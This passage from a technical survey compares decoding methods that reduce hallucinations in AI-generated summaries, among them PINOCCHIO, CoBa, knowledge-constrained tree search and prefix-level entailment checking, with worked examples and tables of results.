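In the bridge example, the source has "1937" but the model gives "1936" the highest probability. Checks 3 to 7 all reject "1936". If checks 2 and 8 also reject it, the result depends only on the entropy. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three options, the entropy is 1.03 (using natural logarithms), just above the XSum threshold, so the program vetoes "1936". If the model gave "1936" a higher probability, with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three options, the entropy would be 0.80 and the wrong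 year would pass.

### Backtracking and giving up

The search keeps a list of rejected paths, and without that list it would be ordinary beam search. With a beam of $B$ prefixes, it works as follows:

1. Extend every prefix by every token, leave out the rejected paths, and take the $2B$ most probable results.
2. Run the checks on these candidates and add the failures to the list.
3. If any candidates pass, continue the beam search with them.
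4. If all of them fail, add the prefixes that led to them to the list, delete the last token of every prefix in the beam and return to step 1.
5. If the search has already used up its allowance of backtracks, stop and return nothing.

The program also discards finished summaries that needed several backtracks (more than two, for example) and have high average entropy. In multi-sentence outputs, it deletes any sentence whose entropy is above 2.75.

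In one XSum article, police described some tablets as "as yet unidentified". BART's summary called them ecstasy, while PINOCCHIO's called them an "unidentified" drug. Backtracking works less well when the model has only one likely continuation. XSum's reference summaries always give a person's first name, even when the source has only "Mr" or "Ms" and a surname. BART therefore keeps generating a first name even after backtracking, so King and colleagues had to add a rule that replaces an unsupported first name with "Mr" or "Ms".

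### What the raters found

Human raters scored the summaries from 1 (made up) to 5 (fully supported) for consistency, the paper's word for faithfulness. A score of 4 means that only minor details lack support. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | XSum, BART | XSum, PINOCCHIO | Concepts, BART | Concepts, PINOCCHIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries written | 282 | 211 | 268 | 207 |
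| Fully supported (5) | 81 (28.7%) | 89 (42.2%) | 56 (20.9%) | 82 (39.6%) |
| At most minor errors (4 or 5) | 200 (70.9%) | 173 (82.0%) | 148 (55.2%) | 159 (76.8%) |
| Larger errors (1 to 3) | 82 | 38 | 120 | 48 |
| Average fluency, out of 5 | 4.79 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.34 |

In relative terms, the share of fully supported summaries rose by 47% on XSum and 89% on the concepts. The 68% improvement King and colleagues report is the average of the two. More than half of the filtered summaries still contained an unsupported detail.

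The filter also made some summaries worse. Where PINOCCHIO wrote a summary, raters scored it as more faithful than BART's in 24% of XSum cases and less faithful in 13%. On the concepts, the figures were 44% and 16%. Only one person rated each summary, and when two raters scored the same summaries, their consistency scores matched 66% of the time on XSum and 55% on the concepts. But they almost never preferred opposite summaries, so the comparison between the systems is more reliable than the individual scores.

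### The price of declining

Part of the improvement comes from PINOCCHIO declining inputs, which it did for 71 of the 282 XSum articles and 61 of the 268 concepts. Declining can raise a system's percentage of good summaries without producing any more of them, so the number of good summaries per input is the fairer measure.

The filter still improves results by that measure. On XSum, 31.6% of all inputs received a fully supported summary, up from 28.7%, and on the concepts 30.6% did, up from 20.9%. The XSum gain is only eight summaries, though, and could easily be chance. King and colleagues use the same measure when they write that recall did not suffer. Their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of written summaries that are fully supported) with recall, are 0.361 for XSum and 0.345 for the concepts. These scores can be reproduced only if recall is the number of fully supported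 summaries divided by all inputs, including those the program declined.

The result depends on counting a summary with one minor error as worthless. If a score of 4 is good enough, the filter reduced the number of usable XSum summaries from 200 to 173, and the number with larger errors from 82 to 38. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad summary does. On the concepts, the filter did better by either standard.

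PINOCCHIO was also not very good at choosing when to decline. BART's own summaries of the XSum articles that PINOCCHIO declined had an average consistency of about 3.5, compared with 3.9 overall. For the concepts, the averages were 3.3 and 3.6.

On the full test sets, PINOCCHIO wrote summaries for 8,345 of 11,333 XSum articles (74%), about the same share as in the human evaluation. But it described only 2,335 of 5,839 concepts (40%), compared with 77% in the human evaluation. The rated concepts came from a separate collection that pairs each concept with the paper likely to have introduced it, so their sources tended to contain more of the information needed for a description. Nobody rated the descriptions from the larger set. If 39.6% of them were fully supported, as in the human evaluation, only 16% of all the concepts would have a fully supported description. That is less than the 20.9%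 that BART achieved without a filter on the rated concepts. The claim about recall holds for the rated concepts but may well fail for the larger, harder set.

Withholding single sentences can discard less good text than declining the whole summary. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored each sentence of a medical summary by how strongly the model's attention concentrated on a particular part of the source, and set aside the lowest-scoring sentences for a clinician to review. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model trained on medical data, setting aside 20% of the sentences raised the supported share of the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%, as judged by another language model. Out of 100 sentences, that removes about 16 unsupported ones and 4 supported ones. Setting aside another 20 raises the share only to 76.8%, and about 12 of those 20 are supported. With Qwen3-8B,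 a general-purpose model, the share rose from 62% to at most about 65% over most of the range of sentences set aside.

### CoBa: two tests and no refusals

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) arrived at much the same idea in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* and learned of PINOCCHIO only after finishing their work. Their method, CoBa, is based on the observation that a harmless-looking word can force the model to guess. Given a text about life with a dog, a model may write "I live in" and then have to name a place that the text never mentions. CoBa deletes "in" and writes "with my dog" instead.

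The basic version of CoBa rejects a token if the model gives it a probability below a threshold, which was 0.2 for Flan-T5, an open model from Google. To check whether low probability signals hallucination, Liu and colleagues looked at summaries in which Maynez and colleagues had marked the hallucinated passages. The first token of such a passage had an average probability of 0.2, while other tokens averaged 0.5 to 0.6. The stricter version, CoBa-d, also rejects a token whose embedding is too far from that of every token in the source. A token has to pass both tests, whereas PINOCCHIO accepts a token that passes any one of its eight.

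The strictness doesn't help with every kind of error. In the bridge example, "1936" passes the first test with a probability of 0.5, and it probably passes the second because its embedding is likely to be close to that of "1937". PINOCCHIO's similarity check avoids this problem by excluding numbers.

CoBa can backtrack as far as necessary, up to ten times the maximum length of a summary. After that it turns off the tests and lets the model write greedily, so every article gets a summary. With moderate thresholds, fewer than 3% of summaries reach the limit, but these are the ones in which the tests rejected the most, and the reader gets them unfiltered.

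The table shows Flan-T5's results on AlignScore, a trained model that scores how well a source supports a summary, where 1 is best. Lookahead is a slower method that generates a trial ending for each of the five most probable next tokens and favors tokens whose endings match the source.

| Dataset | Greedy decoding | Lookahead at every token | CoBa | CoBa-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 0.765 | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.865 |
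| XSum | 0.723 | 0.767 | 0.752 | 0.791 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.840 | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.884 |

Lookahead needed 108 hours for 5,000 Newsroom articles, or about 78 seconds each. CoBa scored higher and was more than ten times as fast, because it only looks up numbers the model has already computed and regenerates a few words. Lookahead scored slightly higher on two other measures of similarity to the source. The gains were much smaller with LLaMA, an open model from Meta. CoBa-d raised its score from 0.701 to 0.729 on Newsroom and by less than 0.01 on the other two datasets.

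These results are weaker evidence than PINOCCHIO's human ratings. Liu and colleagues put XSum's missing opening sentence back into the source, which supplies many of the details that BART had to guess. They also relied entirely on automatic scores. One of these was FactCC, which King and colleagues had compared with their human raters. When a rater preferred one of two summaries, FactCC agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. (AlignScore is newer and was not part of that comparison.)

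### What the model's internals miss

Both methods treat confidence as a sign of support, but Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. A low-entropy mistake automatically passes PINOCCHIO's first check, and a high-probability mistake always passes CoBa's probability test.

A different weakness of attention is that a model can take its words from the right passage and still misreport it. In one XSum article about a university strike, a spokesman for the employers expected "minor impact and minimal student disruption". PINOCCHIO's summary said universities had warned of "minor disruption", putting in quotation marks a phrase that nobody had said. King and colleagues examined 20 faulty concept descriptions and found that incorrect paraphrases and the confusion of two things each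 accounted for about a fifth of the errors.

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, tested a detector that used only the distribution of attention over the source. It identified unfaithful summaries with a balanced accuracy of about 57%, where guessing gives 50%. A checker trained to compare the summary with the source reached 70% to 74%. The attention detector had worked well on translations that were not based on their source at all, but this failure is less common in summaries.

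Hand-set thresholds also have to suit the particular model. In preliminary tests, the settings that worked for BART did not work for PEGASUS, another summarizer. Signals of hallucination can also differ between versions of the same model. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traced how much each component of a model contributes to the words it produces. A large contribution from the final normalisation layer to the numbers in an answer was a sign of hallucination in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but of accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter version.

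Later work therefore tends to learn the rule from examples. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents DESCAPE, which trains a small probe to score the candidates in beam search. It adds only about 10% to the running time, but its results on factual questions are mixed. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a simple classifier on how much each part of a Llama 2 model attends to the source rather than to its own output. At each step the model drafts eight continuations of eight tokens, and the classifier picks the one most likely to be faithful. On XSum, this raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%. The classifier needed only about a thousand labelled summaries to do about as well as an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another), which reached 59.0% after training on 731,000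 examples.

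## Knowledge-constrained tree search: judging a partial text by its likely ending

PINOCCHIO and CoBa assess each word using the evidence available when the model writes it. But the word that leads to a false statement is often harmless on its own, like the "in" of "I live in". Lookahead is meant to catch such words early by estimating how the text will continue. *KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to faithfulness. Its method, knowledge-constrained tree search, guides a frozen model (one whose weights stay unchanged) towards text that a given piece of knowledge supports.

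### The rule for one token

KCTS takes its basic rule from Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, who wanted to control properties such as topic and formality. Let $a$ be the event that the finished text passes the check. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token $y_t$ on the condition that the text will pass:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) = \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; P(a \mid y_{\le t})}{P(a \mid y_{<t})}$$

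The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the rule works like the correction for grammar masks. It multiplies the model's probability for each token by the chance of passing after that token, then rescales the results. Here, an estimate of that chance replaces the exact future validity used for grammar masks.

Suppose a source describes the traffic on a bridge but not its history, and the model has written "The bridge". The model gives the next word "opened" a probability of 0.6 and "carries" 0.4. After "opened", the text usually continues with an invented date, so only 10% of the finished texts pass. After "carries", 90% do. Multiplying each word's probability by its pass rate gives 0.06 for "opened" and 0.36 for "carries". Dividing by their sum, 0.42, gives new probabilities of about 14% and 86%. A check of only the words written so far would not have rejected "opened".

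If the estimates were exact at every step, every finished text would pass. Yang and Klein note that their method cannot guarantee this, because its estimates come from an imperfect classifier and it scores only the 200 most probable tokens.

### Three sources for the estimate

FUDGE trains a small classifier on prefixes. Every prefix of a training text becomes an example with the same label as the finished text. If half the texts with a given beginning pass, the classifier should learn to give that beginning a score of about 0.5.

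In one test, programs had to complete the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, never succeeded unaided. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE 44%. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, mainly because the automatic check was too narrow. To follow a line ending in "I fear", FUDGE produced "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The rhyme "clear" could have come straight after "That's", but adding "pretty" put it on the tenth syllable, as the metre required.

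*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a scorer trained only to compare complete texts may give arbitrary scores to partial ones, so training on partial texts matters. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, avoid this problem by reusing a network that learned to score partial texts during the language model's reinforcement learning.

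A program can also judge each candidate by writing a short trial continuation. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) does this for texts that must contain certain keywords. In one example, a sentence about driving has to include "snow". The model gives "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word, but "snow" is more probable in the continuation from "winter". The program adds a bonus to each prefix's score based on the highest probability that a missing keyword reaches within the next few tokens. When GPT-2 had to write questions from keywords, this raised the share of keywords it used from 90.6% to 100%, and human raters' overall score from 2.51 to 2.76 out of 3. A few tokens are enough to find a keyword, but a test for factual support usually needs a whole claim.

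Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, use neither a trained classifier nor a trial continuation. They put the constraint into words, $C$, and have a language model compute how probable those words are after the prefix $y_{\le t}$:

$$R = \frac{\log p(C \mid y_{\le t})}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the length of the constraint in tokens. For a keyword task, $C$ might be "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". For a factual question it is the text of a retrieved document, so a partial answer scores well if the document is a probable continuation of it.

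This estimate needs no training, but it is rough. The models accurately ranked complete sentences by keyword constraints, but did much worse on pairs of prefixes that differed only in the last word. Many open models got just over 60% of these pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Several also passed 60% at distinguishing complete claims that a document supported from those it did not.

The gains on factual questions were modest. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, tree search raised LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's correctness score from 47.9 with greedy decoding to 50.3, and Vicuna-13B's from 21.1 to 26.3. These figures cover only questions whose retrieved documents supported the answer. The score counts how many of three reference claims an answer contained and doesn't penalize false statements, so the method may have made answers more complete without making them more faithful.

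### The tree search

The FUDGE rule commits to one token at a time. If the estimate is wrong at an early step, the program cannot go back. KCTS explores several continuations before it commits, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. The current prefix is the root of a tree, and each branch is a possible next token. The program repeats four steps:

1. Select: follow the branches from the root to the edge of the explored tree, at each fork taking the token with the highest value of

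$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

2. Expand: add the model's 50 most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. Evaluate: score how well the knowledge supports the text on the selected path.
4. Back up: include this score in the average of every token on the path.

Here $Q$ is the token's average score so far, $P$ the model's probability for it, $n$ the number of visits to it, $N$ the number of visits to the fork, and $c$ a constant that Choi and colleagues set to 3. The second term is a bonus for tokens with a high probability and few visits. In the bridge example, after one visit to each token, "opened" has a value of 0.1 + 1.27 = 1.37 and "carries" 0.9 + 0.85 = 1.75, so the next visit goes to "carries". That visit shrinks the bonus for "carries", so the search then returns to "opened". If the scores stayed at 0.1 and 0.9, roughly three-quarters of 50 visits would go to "carries". After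 50 rounds, KCTS adds the most visited token to the text, makes it the new root and starts again.

Exploring before committing can help a great deal when early mistakes are hard to undo. *Retrieval as Exploration* (2025) tested tree search in a system that finds evidence by generating text constrained to a document collection. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, tree search got 44% of answers exactly right, compared with 18% for beam search.

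Monte Carlo tree search usually evaluates a branch by playing it out to the end, which here would mean finishing the text and testing it. Choi and colleagues skip this step because generating full endings is slow and their scores vary too much. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the same reason for scoring unfinished text instead. The result then depends heavily on the detector that scores it.

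### RIPA: finding where a hallucination starts

A label for a whole text does not show which token introduced the error. Suppose a reply says "The bridge carries two lanes of traffic and opened in 1936", but the source gives no date. FUDGE would label the harmless prefix "The bridge carries two lanes" negative because the complete reply is unfaithful. NADO, another method that Choi and colleagues tested, has the same problem because it gives every token the label of the whole text.

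Choi and colleagues' detector, Reward Inflection Point Approximation (RIPA), learns to label every token 1 until the first hallucinated token and 0 from there on. Later tokens are labelled 0 even if they are correct, because the text already contains a hallucination.

Human labels of this kind are expensive, so the researchers made their own examples in two ways. They paired a correct reply with the wrong piece of knowledge and labelled every token 0. They also cut a correct reply at a random point, gave a model the wrong knowledge and had it finish the reply at a high temperature, which encourages invention, then labelled only the tokens in the new ending 0. They trained the dialogue detector on 20,000 original replies, 10,000 with swapped knowledge and 8,832 with invented endings.

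The labels are noisy. An automatic evaluator scored the original dialogue replies 0.95 on average for groundedness (support by the given knowledge) and the replies with invented endings 0.63, so some of the endings labelled as hallucinated were probably acceptable. For summaries, the average score fell further, from 0.88 to 0.36.

RIPA's labels also don't match what the Bayes rule needs, which is the chance that the finished text will pass. If an invented date usually follows "The bridge opened", that prefix should score low, but RIPA labels it as sound until the date appears. FUDGE's negative labels for harmless beginnings are noise if the error came from a random cut, as it did in this training data, but they are useful if the beginning itself tends to cause the error. KCTS therefore has to rely on the search for much of its information about later errors. The search can reach the date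 in a deeper branch and pass the low score back to "opened", but with 50 visits and 50 possible tokens at every fork, it can look far ahead along only a few paths.

### Results in dialogue and summaries

Choi and colleagues tested KCTS on Flan-T5-XL, the 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, using two tasks. In the first, the model replied to conversations from the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset using a passage from Wikipedia. The researchers supplied the right passage each time, so the test excludes retrieval errors. In the second, the model summarised CNN/Daily Mail articles. The first three columns of the table show scores from UniEval, a trained evaluator, and the last shows scores from MFMA, a separate model that scores factual consistency. All scores are out of 100.

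| Method | Dialogue: groundedness | Dialogue: naturalness | Summaries: consistency | Summaries: MFMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL alone | 75.7 | 71.7 | 86.0 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 83.5 | 73.7 | 90.6 | 71.4 |
| NADO | 81.1 | 74.1 | 93.7 | 72.0 |
| Tree search with a FUDGE-style classifier | 83.9 | 74.5 | 94.3 | 71.3 |
| FUDGE rule with RIPA | 87.9 | 70.3 | 96.6 | 85.1 |
| KCTS (tree search with RIPA) | 91.8 | 62.3 | 96.0 | 85.4 |

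In dialogue, RIPA and the search each added about four points of groundedness, though the search added almost nothing with the older classifier. In summaries, nearly all of the MFMA gain came from RIPA, and the search added little despite needing more computation.

Fine-tuning the same model on the dialogue task gave a groundedness of 95.2 and a naturalness of 76.4, both higher than KCTS's scores. Choi and colleagues prefer not to fine-tune because it is costly and can damage the model's other abilities. That is reasonable, but someone who needs the model only for this task would do better to fine-tune it.

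Three people rated 100 dialogue replies from 1 to 3. Average groundedness was 1.95 for the plain model, 2.19 for FUDGE, 2.37 for KCTS and 2.62 for ChatGPT. For 50 summaries, the scores in the same order were 2.60, 2.90, 2.97 and 2.93. The raters found KCTS no less fluent than the plain model, despite its low automatic score for naturalness. However, two of the three raters co-wrote the paper, and the summary scores for FUDGE and KCTS differ by only 0.07.

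The method still failed when the supplied knowledge did not answer the question. When a user asked whether fish protein powder smelled and tasted good, KCTS produced a reply that praised the taste, although the knowledge covered only the powder's processing and purity.

Stronger models have less room to improve. When Choi and colleagues applied a version of the FUDGE rule with RIPA to GPT-3.5 on 100 dialogues, groundedness rose only from 94.2 to 95.2. The method was also limited because OpenAI's interface returned at most five token probabilities per step.

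### The price of looking ahead

Choi and colleagues measure computation in model passes rather than seconds. For each token, FUDGE needs one language-model pass and one classifier pass per candidate. KCTS needs one pass of each model per simulation. With 50 simulations per token, a 32-token reply takes up to 1,600 language-model passes instead of 32, plus 1,600 classifier passes. Each classifier pass also takes a fair amount of computation, because the classifier, RIPA, is a small add-on to the same language model.

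One remedy is to search only at the start. When KCTS chose the first five tokens and ordinary sampling chose the rest, groundedness was 85.9. This achieved more than 60% of the gain from using KCTS throughout, with less than a sixth of the search.

With trial continuations, the cost grows with the number of candidates times the length of each trial. For a 100-token text and five candidates per step, seven-token trials add 3,500 generated tokens. Trials that run to the end of the text add about 25,000, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that number. (The next section gives measured times for full-summary lookahead.)

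Scoring without trial continuations takes less time but still adds up. Tu and colleagues' method took 63.2 seconds per ELI5 question, against 10.2 for greedy decoding and 22.1 for beam search, and the time grew in proportion to the number of candidates. Processing candidates together helps. *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (2024) scores seven candidates in one batch from the model's internal states, which slowed a Llama 2 model only from 29.1 to 24.8 tokens a second. (Probes for unsafe text, covered later, also read internal states.)

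Two papers avoid running the search while the user waits. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses tree search to create training examples, which moves the extra computation to training. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) replaces lookahead with a second stream of predictions based only on the retrieved text. This still adds noticeable overhead, and the method may repeat errors in the retrieved text.

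### When a bad ending condemns a good beginning

A trial ending is only one of many ways a text could continue. In the earlier bridge example, where the source gives 1937, the prefix "The bridge opened in" is sound, and 40% of the drafts that follow it are true. But a greedy trial writes "1936" every time, so a program that relied on it would always reject the prefix, however often it repeated the trial. Sampling several endings helps, because a single sampled ending fails 60% of the time but the chance that five all fail is about 8%.

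Even the correct figure of 40% can be too pessimistic, because it describes the model without a filter, and the filter may remove "1936" at the next token. The Bayes rule uses the unfiltered figure to preserve the model's own distribution among the texts that pass, but someone who wants one faithful sentence needs to know whether the filtered model can still finish well. KCTS partly accounts for this because its later visits favour the better branches, which raises the average of a prefix that has at least one good continuation.

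In the NeuroLogic experiments, performance improved up to a lookahead of five to seven tokens and then declined, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of predicting further ahead. A classifier can instead judge the prefix directly, but *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) notes that one trained to tell human from machine text becomes more accurate as the text gets longer. Its judgments are therefore least reliable at the beginning, where a mistake affects the most text.

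*Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole candidate answers instead of single tokens, which makes judging full endings computationally practical. An entailment model compares each sentence of a finished answer with passages retrieved for the question. In one example, the model invented a magazine's founding date, which received an entailment score of 0.12, and the search moved to another branch whose date scored 0.98. Across six sets of questions, the search alone cut the contradiction rate from 0.15 to 0.06 and raised the share of exactly correct answers from 25.8% to 31.2%. The share of correct answers is the more trustworthy result because the same entailment model guided the search and measured the contradictions.

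In the full system, which also selects its passages more carefully, increasing the number of simulations from 8 to 24 raised the precision of the answers' support from 0.68 to 0.85, but 64 simulations raised it only to 0.87. More simulations cannot fix a weakness in the scoring rule. The rule gives a sentence 1 point for support, −0.2 for no clear relation and −2 for a contradiction, then keeps the sentence's best score over all the passages. If one passage contradicts a sentence and another is unrelated to it, the sentence therefore scores about −0.2 instead of −2.

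## Checking summaries against their source at every word

KCTS relies on a detector trained for the purpose. An entailment model, which classifies whether a source supports a sentence, could replace that detector, but most entailment models are trained on complete sentences, and a summarizer's next word has to be selected mid-sentence. One solution is to complete a trial draft for each candidate word and check the draft with the entailment model. The other is to train the entailment model on unfinished text.

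### Finishing the draft first

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, modified beam search with BART to check each likely next word against the article. Their program completes the summary greedily from each of these words, and an entailment model estimates the probability that the article supports the result. The program then averages this probability with BART's own probability for the word. In one example, all five summaries from plain beam search wrongly stated that a tennis star had died in a car crash. With the entailment score, the search produced a summary that correctly stated that another person had died.

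The drafts tended to end in similar words whatever the prefix was, so their scores were little help in choosing between prefixes. Sridhar and Visser therefore steered the model's attention towards the parts of the article related to the prefix, and started checking only after a minimum number of words.

Four people rated summaries of 50 articles for faithfulness, and the average rose only from 3.37 to 3.48 out of 5. The researchers report a statistically significant difference only against PINOCCHIO, which scored 3.21, and against a program that edits finished summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, scores fell on all four automatic measures of faithfulness. For one football report, the method produced a summary in which Atletico Madrid had "lost 1-0 to Charles", although Charles was the goalscorer. PINOCCHIO produced no summary of that article.

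Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, obtained better results with a similar search. With one greedy draft per candidate, their rule scores a token $y_t$ as

$$\log P(y_{\le t} \mid x) + w\,h(\hat{y}, x)$$

where $x$ is the article, $\hat{y}$ the finished draft, $h$ a measure of its faithfulness and $w$ a weight. Their $h$ was not an entailment model but BS-Fact, which compares the embeddings of the summary's words with those of the article's words. They chose it because it is quick to compute and agrees fairly well with human judgment. (The later experiments described below ran the same search with an entailment model.)

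Wan and colleagues had three people judge each summary of 200 XSum articles. The share with no factual error rose from 43.5% with plain beam search to 56.5% with lookahead, and the share with a major error fell from 44.5% to 31.5%. Letting beam search finish ten summaries and picking the most faithful one raised the error-free share only to 49.5%. This suggests that checking during the search finds summaries that beam search alone would miss. On CNN/Daily Mail, 98% of the summaries from plain beam search were already error-free, so there was almost no room for improvement.

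A summarizer can also become more faithful by copying more of its source. Wan and colleagues found that, on the same XSum summaries, lookahead reduced originality of wording by about 7% and raised the share of error-free summaries by 30% in relative terms. Raters found the lookahead summaries the most informative of the five kinds compared, so the method did not gain its accuracy by leaving out important content.

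### A checker for unfinished text

*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) eliminates the trial draft. Under its definition, a prefix passes if the source would entail some sensible completion of it, and fails if it already contains an unsupported detail. If the source gives the opening year as 1937, "The bridge opened in" passes and "The bridge opened in the year 1936" fails.

This requirement is weaker than high future validity because it needs only one good ending, so a bad trial ending no longer makes a sound beginning fail.

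To get labelled prefixes for training and testing a checker, the researchers took summaries with known errors and located the first unsupported span in each. They labelled a prefix faithful if it ended before the span and unfaithful if it contained the whole span. They left out prefixes that ended inside the span, because the data do not show at which word the error becomes definite. For example, suppose the unsupported span in "The bridge carries two lanes and opened in the year 1936" is "in the year 1936". The prefixes up to and including "opened" are labelled faithful, the three ending in "in", "the" and "year" are left out, and the whole sentence is labelled unfaithful.

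These labels have the same weakness as RIPA's. If the source gives no date and the marked span is only the year, "The bridge opened in" still counts as faithful, even though the source may not support any way to finish the sentence. The checker can therefore accept the kind of word that CoBa is designed to delete.

GPT-4 produced the training data by marking the first error in existing machine-written summaries and by writing new summaries with one subtle error each, such as a parliament of 170 members where the article had 120. The checker, MiniTruePrefixes, is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Harary and colleagues first trained it on complete texts, which produced a version called MiniTrue, then retrained only its last layer on prefixes. The final version caught an error that two sentence-trained checkers missed, in a summary that began "A US Army veteran has been arrested". The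 army had ended the man's enlistment before basic training.

### A penalty that grows with doubt

At each step of a beam search with three prefixes, the program collects the most probable next tokens until they cover 90% of the probability, up to a limit of 20. The checker gives each extended prefix a probability $p$ of being faithful. If $p$ is below 0.5, the program changes the token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability:

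$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm is negative for these tokens, so the change is a penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets its strength, and the researchers used 5. Tokens above 0.5 keep their original scores.

Suppose the checker gives "1936" a $p$ of 0.3. The logarithm of 0.3/0.7 is −0.85, so the penalty is about −4.2, which multiplies the token's probability by 0.014 before rescaling. If "1936", "1937" and "the" start at the usual 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they end at about 1%, 59% and 39%. At a $p$ of 0.45, the multiplier is only 0.37, and "1936" falls to 27%. At a $p$ of 0.1, the multiplier is about 1 in 59,000, which in effect rules the token out.

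The cut-off of 0.5 mattered. In tuning runs on XSum, the share of supported sentences rose from 72.8% at a cut-off of 0.1 to 76.3% at 0.5, then fell to 60.2% at 0.7. The drop may come from the formula, whose logarithm is positive when $p$ is above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, a token with $p$ = 0.65 therefore receives a bonus, while a better-supported token with $p$ = 0.75 receives nothing. A cut-off of 1, which adjusts every token, raised the share to 79.4%, but overlap with the reference summaries fell. Harary and colleagues also saw a visible loss of quality when they rewarded well-supported tokens as well as penalizing doubtful ones.

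### Results on news summaries

The table shows results for three sizes of Llama model on 2,500 articles from each dataset. "Supported" is the average percentage of a summary's sentences that the source supports, according to MiniCheck, a separate entailment model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 assigned the ratings, from 1 to 5, on 1,000 articles per dataset. Context-aware decoding, explained below, does not use a checker.

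| Model and method | XSum: supported | XSum: rating | XSum: seconds | CNN/DM: supported | CNN/DM: rating | CNN/DM: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no filter | 66.7 | 2.53 | 1.7 | 71.7 | 3.23 | 1.9 |
| 1B, full-draft lookahead | 70.9 | 3.03 | 114.1 | 75.9 | 3.28 | 158.9 |
| 1B, context-aware decoding | 70.1 | 3.05 | 13.3 | 75.5 | 3.34 | 20.0 |
| 1B, prefix check | 74.8 | 3.13 | 4.8 | 79.2 | 3.41 | 5.7 |
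| 3B, no filter | 76.2 | 3.34 | 3.1 | 80.1 | 3.68 | 4.5 |
| 3B, prefix check | 82.4 | 3.59 | 5.4 | 85.8 | 3.73 | 7.2 |
| 8B, no filter | 81.5 | 3.63 | 5.3 | 87.9 | 3.87 | 6.8 |
| 8B, prefix check | 87.0 | 3.84 | 7.2 | 90.8 | 3.90 | 9.2 |

With the 8B model, the prefix check reduced the share of unsupported sentences from 18.5% to 13.0% on XSum and from 12.1% to 9.2% on CNN/Daily Mail. The method also worked with OLMo, another family of open models, although the 7B version improved by only about two points on each dataset.

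For the 1B model on XSum, lookahead gained 4.2 points and took 114 seconds per summary, while the prefix check gained 8.1 points and took under five seconds. The difference was much smaller in GPT-4.1's rating of the summaries, which rose by 0.50 with lookahead and by 0.60 with the prefix check. Speed is therefore a stronger reason than faithfulness to prefer the prefix check on XSum.

The two methods in this comparison used different checkers. Lookahead used MiniTrue, which was trained only on complete texts. When Harary and colleagues applied MiniTrue directly to prefixes, the 1B model scored 72.4. So 1.5 of the 3.9 points between lookahead and the prefix check came from dropping the trial drafts, and 2.4 came from training on prefixes. That training mattered even more for the 8B model. With MiniTrue as the checker, that model's share of supported sentences fell from 81.5% without filtering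 to 79.7%, although GPT-4.1 rated the summaries slightly higher than the unfiltered ones.

The candidates share the article and everything written so far, so the checker processes that common part once and stores the result. It then needs only one extra step per candidate, usually about six per token. For the 1B model, this should multiply the arithmetic by seven, but the measured time was only about 2.8 times as long because the checker handles the candidates in batches. For the 8B model, it was 1.4 times as long, since the checker is small compared with the model.

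Adding a filter to a small model can also replace using a larger one. On XSum, the 3B model with the prefix check matched the unfiltered 8B model, with 82.4% of sentences supported against 81.5%, in about the same time and half the memory. On CNN/Daily Mail, the larger model remained ahead, by 87.9% to 85.8%, and evaluation with GPT-4.1 also favored it. The 8B model is probably the better choice when there is enough memory for it, with the filter added if a third more time is acceptable.

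### Why a weak checker can still help

MiniTruePrefixes makes many mistakes. Its F1 score for unfaithful prefixes was 47.6 on RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written text in which people marked the errors. The published scores and counts imply that it caught about 53% of the unfaithful prefixes and flagged about 6% of the faithful ones. Faithful prefixes were twelve times as common, so 57% of the prefixes it flagged were faithful. In the first third of a sentence, its F1 was only 27.0, though still above MiniTrue's 4.9.

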